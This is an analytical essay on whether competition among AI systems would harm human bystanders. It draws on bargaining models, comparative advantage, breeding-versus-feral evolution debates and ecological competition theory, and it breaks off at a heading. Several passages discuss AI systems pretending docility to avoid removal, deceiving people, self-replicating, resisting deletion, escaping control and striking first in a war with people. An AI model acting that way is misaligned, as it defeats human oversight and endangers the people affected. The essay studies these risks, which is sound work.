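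Most human conflicts end in a bargain because war destroys things that both sides want. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of this to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Suppose that AI systems and people disagree over how to divide some resources, that the AI systems would win a war with probability *p*, and that the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources. The winner takes whatever is left. On average, war would bring the AI systems *p*(1 − *d*) and people (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both sides therefore prefer peace if the AI systems receive a share *x* such that

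*p*(1 − *d*) < *x* < 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is exactly as wide as *d*, the share of resources a war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each can expect 40% from fighting, and any division that gives both more than 40% is better for both.

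Goldstein nevertheless thinks a war between AI systems and people is fairly likely, because the conditions for such a deal may be missing. Both sides might be too confident, since AI abilities are hard to measure and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. If each side believed it had a 70% chance of winning, each would demand at least 56% of the resources, for a total of at least 112%. Some people might also assume that a machine can only be a servant, and see no need to bargain with it.

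Even with accurate information, a deal may fail because one side is growing stronger. If people expect AI systems to be much more powerful in ten years, people cannot trust the systems to keep today's agreement and may prefer to fight while they can still win. The AI systems may foresee this and strike first. An off switch is especially hard to bargain over, since whoever controls it gains power over the next bargain. A war may also be hard to limit. Human enemies can sometimes tacitly agree to stop at a coastline or spare civilians, but AI systems may have no territory or civilians for humans to spare in return.

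Goldstein wants better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on their growth, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. These measures might make an agreement easier to reach, but they would not guarantee that it left people enough to live on. If AI systems had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the resources, people's share under the model would be between about 1% and 2%. Goldstein accepts that the model no longer applies at the extreme, where the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting, like a person stepping on an ant-hill.

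The model also has only two sides. With many competing AI systems, people could persuade one company's systems to leave a river alone, and another company's systems could still pump it dry. An agreement to protect the river would have to bind all the competitors, including any that arrived later.

### Whether trade would pay people enough to live on

David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to think that people could earn something even if machines were better at everything. The law concerns what a worker gives up by doing one job instead of another. Suppose that in an hour, an AI system can answer 100 customer calls or translate 100 pages, while a person can answer five calls or translate one page. A person who spends an hour answering calls frees the AI system to translate five more pages. The person could have translated only one page in that time, so any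 payment worth between one and five pages leaves both sides better off.

The law of comparative advantage does not guarantee a minimum wage. Suppose an AI system answers 100 calls an hour and a person answers five. If an hour of computing costs $1, the AI system answers each call for a cent, and nobody will pay a person more than that, so the person can earn at most five cents an hour. If computing is scarce and an hour costs $1,000, each call costs $10 and the same person could earn up to $50 an hour. The person's skill and comparative advantage are the same in both cases.

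The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people might keep good jobs however capable AI becomes. His argument requires limits on the amount of AI that do not equally limit people. His examples are a shortage of computing power and restrictions on how much energy and land data centres may use. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* offers a similar reason for hope, which is that people are short of time while AI is short of computing power.

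Competition among AI companies could weaken this protection in two ways. As the companies build more computers, computing becomes cheaper, which lowers the maximum anyone would pay a person to do the same work. The computers also take up land and energy that people need to grow and cook food. A wage of $50 an hour would not be enough to live on if demand from data centres had raised the price of a meal to $100. Legal limits on the land and energy that data centres use would address both problems, but governments would have to impose them on every competitor.

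Yudkowsky uses horses to make the point about wages. Comparative advantage did not protect them when cars arrived, because it is not always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. Ricardo's calculation, as MIRI presents it, assumes that the workers continue to exist. Comparative advantage also did not stop Europeans from taking land in the Americas, since the land could be worth more to them than trade with the people who lived on it.

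*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* accepts this conclusion but disputes the example. Ricardo's traders cannot end up worse off by trading, because they can refuse a deal and live on what they produce themselves. Horses never had that choice, so the law of comparative advantage did not apply to them. People own themselves and can refuse a bad job, but they can live without it only if they still have land, water and clean air, which competing AI systems might use up.

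Horses fared a little better than the usual account suggests. According to a comment under the same article, the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, but has since risen to 6.65 million. People now keep many horses for pleasure, and some human work might survive for a similar reason. People may go on paying to watch human athletes, for example, even if machines play better. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that Europe still has 90% fewer horses than in 1890, and that nothing in economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

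The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks the comparison with horses leaves out ownership. His *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people own AI systems and will spend the gains on things that other people can produce. Horses owned nothing and could not use new technology to make their own work more productive. Tabarrok (2025) says in a follow-up, *What About The Horses?*, that the horse comparison was one of the most common objections he received.

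Ownership protects people better than wages because it can pay those who have no work to sell, but it protects only those who own something. A few people might own nearly all the AI systems and spend their gains mostly on what other AI systems make. *On comparative advantage and AGI* therefore suggests taxes, a basic income and shares in AI profits, though it warns that rich countries might help only their own citizens. All three measures need a government strong enough to collect the money from the companies competing for it.

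### Which protections depend on AI systems needing people

Mutualism depends most directly on AI systems needing people. Richards and colleagues think a superintelligent AI would recognise that it needs us and try to keep us alive. But it would have to preserve only as many people as it needed. People need plants for oxygen, yet they have cleared vast areas of forest. AI systems that needed a few million miners, engineers and builders would have a reason to keep those people fed, but no similar reason to feed everyone else.

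Being useful also doesn't guarantee good treatment. In Wu's worst case, the AI systems enslave people because they are still useful. Domestication is a less brutal version, and some optimists point out that a pet cat may have an easier life than a wild one. But chickens and their owners also depend on each other, and owners who need the income from their chickens may still keep them in crowded sheds. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems that want to escape human control recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, then use that help against other people.

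Competition tends to reduce this dependence, as it does in Critch's production web. The Scientific American essay advises people to keep an economic role, but companies that kept people in jobs machines could do more cheaply would lose business to companies that automated those jobs. Richards and colleagues answer that full automation would take a long time, and that each major step, from mining to chip factories, would give people a chance to intervene. This is an advantage over the moas, which had no warning. But a government that sees the danger may still approve the next factory if it expects a rival country to build one anyway.

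People don't have to be useful to bargain if they could do serious damage. A country with nothing to sell can still get concessions if it has missiles. A balance among AI systems can also protect people who aren't useful, provided that at least one powerful system gains from their survival or cares about it. Indifference protects people who are neither useful nor dangerous, but only if the AI systems use a small share of the available land, water and energy.

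Property and law depend on who enforces them. A court can order a company to stop polluting a river because officials, and if necessary the police, will carry out the order. It hardly matters whether the company needs the people who drink from the river. If AI systems took over policing as well, people's rights would be secure only as long as those systems kept obeying the courts. Governments can impose limits on land and energy more easily while AI companies still rely on human workers, officials and soldiers. If governments wait until the companies no longer need these people, nobody may be left who can make the companies comply.

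## The case that AI systems are bred by people and do not compete as wild species do

People decide which AI systems to copy, a form of control that moas never had over their hunters. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that this makes AI development more like dog breeding than competition in the wild. If they are right, microbes and weeds, which nobody bred, may be the wrong comparison.

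### Selection with and without foresight

Hendrycks bases his prediction of selfish AI on Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal success. Friederich and Boudry accept that AI development can meet these conditions. However, the conditions hold whether or not someone chooses which variants succeed, so they apply both to wolves in a forest, where hunger and disease determine which animals leave young, and to dogs in a kennel, where the owner decides. Hendrycks sets this difference aside because it matters little to biological theory. Friederich and Boudry reply that it matters a great deal to his prediction, since the selfishness he expects is typical of creatures that nobody breeds.

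The argument uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He compares populations on several scales, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly success varies with small changes in design, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Animals that inherit small random mutations from their parents are close to the full Darwinian case. Empires are marginal because they grow at different rates but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without varying.

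AI development differs from evolution in the wild in several ways. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small changes to add up. They can also take ideas from a competitor's product, whereas an animal gets nearly all its genes from its parents. Engineers also have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Friederich and Boudry consider this foresight the most important difference, especially when people use it to decide which systems to keep.

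Borrowing between companies makes AI development less like ordinary evolution, but it doesn't necessarily make the rivals less harmful. If one company finds a profitable trick that harms other people, its competitors can copy it within months. The rivals' products then become more alike, and the effects they have in common grow.

### What breeders select for

Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people bred them to be. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, so aggressive dogs are less likely to have puppies. Competition among dogs to reproduce therefore makes them gentler. AI companies likewise try to remove systems that deceive or disobey, and customers prefer systems that help them.

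Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are much more domesticated. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release after GPT-4, so GPT-5 did not emerge from competition among language models in the wild.

Domestication does not make an animal or a machine safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Friederich and Boudry acknowledge this and claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want.

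Breeders under pressure might want the wrong things. Friederich and Boudry answer this concern with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, two dangerous technologies that became safer while companies and states competed over them. Airlines with poor safety lose passengers. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Strict regulation pushed nuclear reactor designs towards safety.

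Friederich and Boudry admit that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power. Engineers can prepare for a reactor losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in too many ways to list beforehand. Its developers also can't fully explain how it works. Friederich and Boudry respond that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes, although potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. Breeders can therefore select for a purpose without understanding the mechanism, but the poisonous potatoes show that this doesn't guarantee a safe result.

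A clever system might also pretend to be docile so that its developers would keep it. Friederich and Boudry point out that a system would need selfish aims before it had a reason to pretend, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to an argument based on natural selection, but the aims could have another source, such as a flaw in training. Friederich and Boudry accept that their argument does not rule this out.

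Their main concession is that AI systems that "go feral" and copy themselves without supervision could become selfish for the reasons Hendrycks gives, if they varied and competed for computing time and money. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral organisms, points out that many domesticated animals and plants have returned to nature, even though domestication can leave them worse at living there.

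Friederich and Boudry add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. This would make the process less Darwinian but not necessarily safer for people, since the systems would be planning for their own purposes.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published an article on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term for AI systems whose components, ways of learning and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which success depends on open competition and people gradually lose control.

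Some of the evidence about ecosystems comes from Tierra, a virtual world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small programs in Tierra copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processor time. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selective pressure was for fast copying, which made the programs shorter. Parasites then evolved that needed other programs to reproduce. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes later parasites of the parasites, defences against them and programs that cooperated. Ray had not designed any of this. Tierra is good evidence that open competition can produce exploitation, but it had no bystanders, so it cannot show how competition affects them.

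Müller and colleagues use the rise of oxygen as an example of harm to bystanders. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that they cite the photosynthetic microbes as a case of catastrophe without intention. The example supports that point well, whether or not the microbes competed with each other.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that AI systems and people share resources, so an AI system that copies itself efficiently will "sooner or later" divert some that people need to survive. This does not necessarily follow, because a shortage of chips, or of people to make them, could stop the system's growth first.

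Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less dangerous than the ecosystem scenario, but not safe. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping from the farm, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

Boudry replied in a PNAS letter called "Domesticated, not feral". *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, his longer version of the same arguments, gives chess programs as a counterexample. Over decades, developers made these programs strong enough to beat any grandmaster, and the programs are no harder to control than before. The example shows that ability in one field does not bring a desire for power. But a chess program can only choose moves, so the example is weak evidence about an AI agent that can write and run its own software.

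Boudry and his opponents also disagree about what counts as breeding. Anyone can download an open-weights model, change it and pass it on, so Müller and colleagues think AI development already looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders. He argues that when breeders want different things, AI systems are less likely to all become selfish in the same way.

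This is a good argument as long as the breeders' aims differ. Dog owners who want sheepdogs, lapdogs and greyhounds breed for different traits. But companies that all want users to spend more time with their products will favor similar traits in their AI systems, however many companies there are.

They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code and keeps a collection of the resulting versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry still considers it breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions produce successors. He is right about the present system, though it would be fairly easy to replace the tests with something nobody chose, such as how long a version stays in operation.

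Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that breeding itself could go wrong. Developers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. If customers give the system ten million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times daily.

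In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and knew nothing about genes. But a dog that turns vicious can bite only the people near it, whereas a company may run millions of copies of an AI system, all with the same hidden fault. Such a failure may do too much harm for AI developers to learn from their mistakes as dog breeders did.

Deception is another point of dispute. Müller and colleagues think that a deceptive system could gain influence over people and use it to become able to copy itself. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate the people who wrote their training texts. In biology, he says, a deceiver or its genes must gain from the deception, while a language model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. Even so, someone who loses money to an AI system's lie is harmed just as much whether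 or not the system gains from it.

Much of the remaining dispute is about timing. The April article said that known AI agents were not capable of full self-replication. By July, its authors could cite experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They claim that this copying makes the ecosystem scenario possible, not that evolution caused it. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they want regulation before anyone can be sure how close the danger is. Boudry objects that too much caution also kills people, for example when countries reject nuclear power and burn coal instead.

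Both sides distinguish selection under human control from open competition between systems that copy themselves, and both consider such competition dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides disagree about how close the danger is, whether scattered users and companies still count as breeders, and whether selecting for ability weakens control.

### What happens after an escape

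Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, either by accident or because somebody deliberately releases them. He also agrees with Müller and colleagues that trying to delete them would favour the ones that are hardest to delete. Suppose one of 1,000 copies can survive a clean-up that deletes 99% of the others. About 10 ordinary copies and one resistant copy will remain. If they multiply back to 1,000 in the same proportions, about 90 will be resistant, and after another clean-up about 90% of the survivors will be resistant.

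Boudry nevertheless expects a long contest rather than a catastrophe. His reasons are that computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without disaster, that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that obedient AI systems could hunt the feral ones. The comparison with computer viruses is weak because, as Friederich and Boudry note in their paper, most viruses copy themselves without evolving. Parasites are not a close match either, because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, while AI systems that could power and repair themselves would not need people to survive. Help from obedient systems is a better reason for hope, if there are enough of them and they remain obedient.

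A warning about feral AI is hard to act on without a way to tell when a system is becoming capable of it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore propose assessing five properties:

- whether a system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether changes to its instructions, memory or tools persist;
- whether it has ways to produce new variants;
- whether rewards, users or markets favour some variants over others;
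- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a robot.

Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry. Regulators would then ask whether a system can become a lineage, which is more useful than asking only how intelligent it is, since a fairly simple program can spread. Before a release, developers would have to meet fixed thresholds. For example, no system could deploy itself without supervision, and each one would have to pass shutdown tests. But Rana and Singh don't say how much variation or persistence would be too much.

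Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a way to think about one such quantity, which is the size of a population. They call their model a toy theory and do not use it to predict real numbers. In the model, a population of AI systems repeatedly tries to add more systems and also loses some, for example because people shut them down. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *κ* is the average number of systems that a success adds per existing member, and *μ* is the fraction lost in the same period, the population grows when

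*p* > *μ* / *κ*

Suppose 20% of the systems disappear each week, and a success adds one new system for every two that exist. The population then grows on average only if the chance of success is above 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. At 30%, a population of 100 gains an average of 15 systems and loses 20, while a population of 1,000 gains an average of 150 and loses 200. If the chance of success doesn't depend on the number of systems, a large population shrinks at the same rate as a small one.

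Cooperation changes this. Suppose systems working together have a 30% chance of success if there are 10 of them, 40% if there are 100, and 50% if there are 1,000. A group of 10 will tend to shrink, but a group of 1,000 can expect to gain 250 and lose 200, even though its individual systems are no more capable. The critical size is 100. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who showed with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

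The model may make growth easier than it would be in reality, because it assumes that resources never run short and that a large population is no more likely to lose members than a small one. People might notice 1,000 unauthorised systems much sooner than 10. Still, Crawley and Tanaka sensibly conclude that safe behaviour in a small group does not guarantee safety in a large one. They suggest increasing the number of agents gradually, in controlled conditions, and testing at each step.

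No evolution takes place in this model. The systems don't have to vary or become more selfish over the generations, so Friederich and Boudry's argument against natural selection does not rule out the growth of such a population. Rivalry could stop that growth, though. With a critical size of 100, ten groups of 50 that refused to work together would all tend to shrink, while a single group of 500 would tend to grow. In this case, division between AI systems would protect people, at least until one of the groups passed the critical size.

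### Obedient systems with rival owners

Friederich and Boudry's argument is a serious problem for any version of the analogy in which AI systems must become wild before they can do harm. At present, people choose which systems to copy, and they can choose docile ones. But those people work for companies and governments that compete with each other, and an obedient system helps its owner compete.

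Suppose ten advertising companies each have a perfectly obedient AI system. Any company that doubles its computing power can win $1 million of business from the other nine. If all ten do so, they end up with the same customers as before but use about twice as much electricity. The efforts to take each other's customers are the opposed component, and they cancel out. The additional demand for electricity is the common component, and it affects everyone on the same power grid, even though every system has obeyed its owner.

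A breeder's control over a species may do little to help bystanders. Friederich and Boudry report that people and their domesticated animals make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Farmers selected cattle to suit themselves, and although cattle are mostly docile, this does not help a wild antelope whose grassland has become a cattle farm. Similarly, selecting AI systems for obedience protects their owners, and it protects other people only as far as the owners care about them or have to take them into account.

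As an example of harmful breeding, Boudry compares AI systems that users and companies select for engagement to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He is right that the harm comes from a human desire for profit and not from blind evolution. But tobacco companies also competed for smokers, and smokers as a group suffered. The analogy with competing species requires rivals whose effects on others add up, and those rivals can be companies as well as microbes.

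The success of aviation is less reassuring in this light. Passengers can refuse to fly with a dangerous airline, so competition gives airlines a reason to protect them. People under the flight path who buy no tickets may have no such influence over an airline's noise. Nuclear power is a better precedent, because safer reactors also protect neighbours who buy nothing from the company. Friederich and Boudry attribute such successes partly to regulation, safety standards and liability laws, which can restrain every competitor.

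Unlike microbes, AI developers can foresee some harms and accept common rules, which gives people a real chance to prevent competition from causing shared harm. But making each AI system more obedient would not be enough. In the advertising example, perfect obedience did not reduce electricity use, whereas a limit on all ten companies would have kept it down without any of them losing a customer.

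## When the effects of rivals on a third party add up and when they cancel

People who expect rivalry to bring safety and people who expect it to bring harm can both accept that some effects of competition cancel out while others add up, as in the advertising example. They disagree first about which effects will be larger when many AI systems compete. Some simple models from statistics and ecology show what the answer depends on.

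### Many small pushes

In a simple model, *N* AI systems all affect the level of a lake that supplies a town's drinking water. Each system's effect has two parts. The common part, *s*, is the amount every system lowers the lake, for example because every data centre needs cooling. The independent part comes from the system's particular job and may raise or lower the lake. Its typical size is σ (sigma), the standard deviation.

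The common parts add up to *N* × *s*. The independent parts partly cancel, so their sum is typically only about √*N* × σ. If *s* is 0.1 and σ is 1, a single system's independent part is typically ten times as large as its common part. With 100 systems, the two sums are equal, at about 10 each. With 10,000 systems, the common sum is 1,000 and the independent sum is about 100, so the common sum is ten times as large.

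This is hard to notice in individual systems. If the independent parts follow a bell curve, about 46% of the systems raise the lake's level on balance, so someone who inspected a few might conclude that their effects were mixed. All 10,000 together would still almost certainly lower the level.

So far, each new system has added its own power to the total. If people instead divide a fixed amount of power among more systems, the common push stays at 0.1, while the typical independent push shrinks from 1 for a single system to 0.01 for 10,000 systems. This gives both sides of the debate some support, because dividing power protects people from the peculiarities of any one system, which might have been terrible or wonderful for them, but not from what all the systems do.

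The cancelling also requires the systems' mistakes and quirks to be unrelated, which Bayesian Investor doubts. A correlation of only 0.01 between any two systems' quirks would raise the typical sum for 10,000 systems from 100 to about 1,000. The combined effect on the town would no longer be small, though nobody could say beforehand whether it would help or harm.

When rivals deliberately oppose each other, their effects can cancel more completely than those of systems that differ by chance, and fighting also uses up effort they could have spent on something else. If each of the 10,000 systems spends half its effort on fighting, the common sum falls from 1,000 to 500 and the independent sum from 100 to 50. Fighting therefore gives the lake some protection, but the 10,000 systems would have to spend 99% of their effort on each other to bring the common sum down to 10, the level for 100 peaceful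 systems.

Even this assumes that fighting does no harm of its own. If a system lowers the lake by 0.2 when it fights full-time and by 0.1 when it works full-time, spending half the time fighting raises the common sum from 1,000 to 1,500. The advertising companies are an extreme case, because they used all their extra electricity to compete with each other.

### Stalemates measured in bits

Adding up pushes works for a single quantity, such as the level of a lake, but rivals can change the world in many respects at once. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a more general measure. It ranks all possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences and counts those that are at least as good as the one the optimizer achieved. Then

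optimization in bits = log₂(number of all outcomes / number at least as good)

Each extra bit means that the optimizer has hit a target half as large.

Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible outcomes, about a million. All the rivals prefer the same 2¹⁰ (1,024) of them, in which, say, machines get most of the land and energy. Moving the world into this set takes 10 bits. Within the set, each rival wants a different group of 32 outcomes, which takes 5 more bits to reach. People would accept a quarter of all the outcomes, but only 16 of the 1,024 that the rivals prefer, or 1/64.

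Two different results could both count as a stalemate here. If the rivals block each other completely and leave the world unchanged, people keep their 25% chance of an acceptable outcome. If the rivals together bring about the set of 1,024 and block each other only over the last 5 bits, people's chance falls to 1/64, or about 1.6%, which is a sixteenth of what it was.

A victory for one rival would, on average, be no better or worse for people than the second kind of stalemate, but it could matter a lot which rival won. If all 16 acceptable outcomes lie within one rival's group of 32, that rival's victory would give people a 50% chance of an acceptable outcome, and any other rival's victory would give them none. People would then have good reason to support that rival, as Wu suggests, if they could tell which one it was.

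The example assumes that no rival blocks a step that all of them want. This is reasonable for some steps, such as repealing a law that restricts them all. It is less clear for electricity, because each system wants it for itself and may want to deny it to the others, just as armies that all need fuel still bomb each other's refineries. If destroying a rival's power station is easier than building and defending one, the systems' efforts could partly cancel out even when they share an instrumental goal.

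Rivals can also harm people without preferring any of the same outcomes. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch into the right position releases a little waste heat, perhaps a single photon, which nobody minds. More generally, optimizers put the things they care about in order and push the disorder into things they don't care about. Yudkowsky does not discuss bystanders, but a bystander may depend on things that all the rivals ignore, and the rivals' waste would then add up.

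The numbers in the example are invented, and Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. The result also depends on what would happen without the rivals. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares measures that start from a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the optimizer does nothing. Treating all million outcomes as equally likely probably understates people's original position, because they have already shaped much of the world to suit themselves. If their default chance of an outcome that suits them were 90%, they would lose even more in the second kind of stalemate.

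### Why a stronger competitor can leave less for a bystander

Neither model shows how competition affects the amount each rival takes. For drawdown, the ecologist David Tilman developed a theory about species that need the same limited resource. It uses a quantity called R* ("R-star"), the lowest resource level at which a species can maintain its population.

Algae that need phosphate are a typical case. If phosphate is plentiful, a species grows at close to its maximum rate, *r*. At a phosphate level *R*, it grows at the rate *rR*/(*K* + *R*), where *K* is the level at which growth is half the maximum. The species also loses a fraction *m* of its population each day. The population holds steady when growth equals loss:

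*rR*/(*K* + *R*) = *m*

Multiplying both sides by *K* + *R* gives *rR* = *mK* + *mR*. Solving for *R* gives

R* = *mK*/(*r* − *m*)

A species' population grows when the phosphate level is above its R* and shrinks when the level is below it. As the population grows, it uses more phosphate, so the level falls. A species therefore has a low R* if it grows fast, loses few members or grows well on very little phosphate.

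In this hypothetical example, three species each have a *K* of 1 and an *m* of 0.1 a day. Their maximum growth rates are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 a day, so their R* values are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25. The table gives the daily change in each population at three phosphate levels.

| Species | R* | Phosphate at 1.0 | Phosphate at 0.5 | Phosphate at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 1.0 | 0 | −3.3% | −6% |
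| First rival | 0.5 | +5% | 0 | −4% |
| Stronger rival | 0.25 | +15% | +6.7% | 0 |

On its own, the bystander keeps the phosphate at 1.0. The first rival arrives and multiplies until the phosphate falls to 0.5, and the bystander's population then halves about every three weeks. Next, the stronger rival arrives and lowers the phosphate to 0.25. It drives out the first rival, but the bystander now declines faster, halving in less than 12 days.

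Adding phosphate to the lake wouldn't save the bystander, because R* doesn't depend on the supply. A larger supply supports a larger population of the stronger rival, which brings the phosphate back down to 0.25. Removing the first rival wouldn't help either as long as the stronger one remained.

In this model, the lowest R* among the rivals, not their average, determines how much phosphate is left. If each species' R* were a random number between 0 and 1, one species alone would leave the phosphate at 0.5 on average, while ten competing species would leave it at about 0.09. A species without rivals could do just as much damage if its R* were equally low, but having more competitors makes it more likely that one of them has a very low R*.

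Experiments mostly support Tilman's theory. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a meta-analysis in which about 75% of tests agreed with it. Of 25 studies of phytoplankton, the group that includes floating algae, 23 supported it strongly. Much less is known about how well the theory predicts competition in natural communities, where conditions keep changing.

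The rule that the lowest R* wins has two limitations that matter for bystanders. As *High predictability of direct competition between marine diatoms* explains, it leaves out interference, in which competitors harm each other directly. It also assumes that one resource limits all the species. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* restates Tilman's two conditions for coexistence. A different resource must limit each species, and each species must consume more of the resource that limits it most. A bystander that mainly needs a different resource can therefore survive next to a much stronger competitor.

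Chance can also make the prediction wrong, particularly if the species grow slowly. Pedruski, Fussmann and Gonzalez (2015), in *Predicting the outcome of competition when fitness inequality is variable*, simulated pairs of species competing for one resource, starting with 1 to 512 individuals of each. If the species grew fast and were not too rare at the start, the stronger one won reliably with a difference of only about 3% between their R* values. If they grew only slightly faster than they died, some pairs with a difference of about 22% still coexisted after 20,000 time steps. The weaker species won in up to 34% of simulations, depending on the conditions. So a bystander can appear to coexist with a rival that is slowly replacing it.

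When AI companies bid for electricity, the counterpart of the algae's R* is the highest price at which a buyer can afford to keep going. If households can pay 30 cents for a unit of electricity, one company 50 cents and a more efficient company 80 cents, the efficient company can outbid everyone. With a fixed supply and unlimited demand from data centres, it would push the price up towards 80 cents. The other company would go out of business, but households would still be unable to afford electricity. Unlike the algae's demand, though, a company's demand may have a limit, and new power stations would then eventually bring the price down.

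### When one rival protects a bystander from another

In the algae example, the newcomer took even more of what the bystander needed than the first rival had. But a newcomer that harms the first rival a lot and the bystander only a little helps the bystander overall, which ecologists call indirect facilitation. Pianka's *Indirect Interactions Between Species* describes two species as indirect mutualists if each holds back the other's competitor.

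The standard model of competition, named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, shows how large the benefit can be. *A*, *B* and *C* are the population sizes of three species, each of which would grow to a size of 1 on its own. *B* harms *C* by 0.8, which means that each unit of *B* lowers the size that *C* can reach by 0.8. *A* harms *B* by 0.9 and *C* by only 0.1. To keep the example simple, no other species harms another. The populations hold steady when

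*A* = 1

*B* = 1 − 0.9*A*

*C* = 1 − 0.8*B* − 0.1*A*

Without *A*, *B* is 1 and *C* is 0.2. When *A* arrives, *B* falls to 0.1 and *C* rises to 0.82.

This depends on *A* itself doing little harm to *C*. If *A* harms *C* by an amount *a*, *C* ends up at 0.92 − *a*, so it gains only if *a* is below 0.72. That limit is the share of *B* that *A* removes (0.9) times the harm *B* was doing to *C* (0.8). If *a* is between 0.72 and 0.92, *C* survives but is worse off than it was with *B* alone. If *a* is any higher, *C* dies out.

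The same test applies to Boudry's hope that obedient AI systems would hunt feral ones. If feral systems take 80% of a town's electricity and obedient systems shut down 90% of them, the town gets back 72% of its supply. The obedient systems have helped the town only if they use less than that.

Two rivals that are equally bad for the bystander *C* don't produce this benefit, however strongly they compete. If each harms *C* by 0.8 and the other rival by 0.9, both settle at about 0.53, and *C* falls from 0.2 with one rival to about 0.16 with two. Their competition prevents most of the second rival's harm from adding to the first's. If the rivals harm each other by only 0.5, both settle at about 0.67 and *C* dies out.

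Microbes have shown indirect facilitation in the laboratory. de Scally and McDonald (2025), in *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*, took yeast and *E. coli* that had evolved together for up to 4,000 generations and introduced 12 other strains of bacteria. They also let the invaders compete with the yeast and the *E. coli* separately. In 8 of 36 cultures with all three species, the outcome differed from what the results for pairs predicted, each time because the yeast survived. One invader, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, could outcompete the yeast when *E. coli* was absent, but died out when *E. coli* was present, and the yeast survived.

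This is probably because the *E. coli* needed much the same food as the invaders but different food from the yeast. After 4,000 generations together, the yeast grew as well in liquid that *E. coli* had already fed on as in fresh liquid, but the invaders grew very poorly in the used liquid. The *E. coli* therefore eliminated the invaders before they could do much damage to the yeast. In a computer model of the three species, the *E. coli* protected the yeast once its harm to the invader exceeded 1 on the scale used in the example above.

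The experiment is good evidence that one competitor can save a third party from another, but the yeast did not flourish. *E. coli* cells usually outnumbered yeast cells by at least ten to one. The experiment also lasted only seven days after each invader arrived. And the yeast had had thousands of generations to adapt to its protector, far more than people would have to adapt to new AI systems.

Benefits of this kind may be common among wild species, not just the invasive mussels, cats and rats that provide the best-known field examples. Stone and Roberts (1991) used a mathematical model of competing species to estimate their effects on each other, including all indirect effects. They found that between 20% and 40% of the interactions must be beneficial, and the field data they surveyed broadly agreed. They argued that every species would suffer from every other only if the environment were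 nearly constant and the species very similar, which they thought implausible.

That is some of the stronger evidence against assuming that more rivals always mean more harm. But 60% to 80% of the interactions were still harmful or neutral, and the evidence covers species that live together, not those that competition has already removed. Similarity may also be more plausible among AI systems trained on similar data, and rivals with nearly the same needs would be more likely to take the same things from people.

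### What decides whether another rival helps

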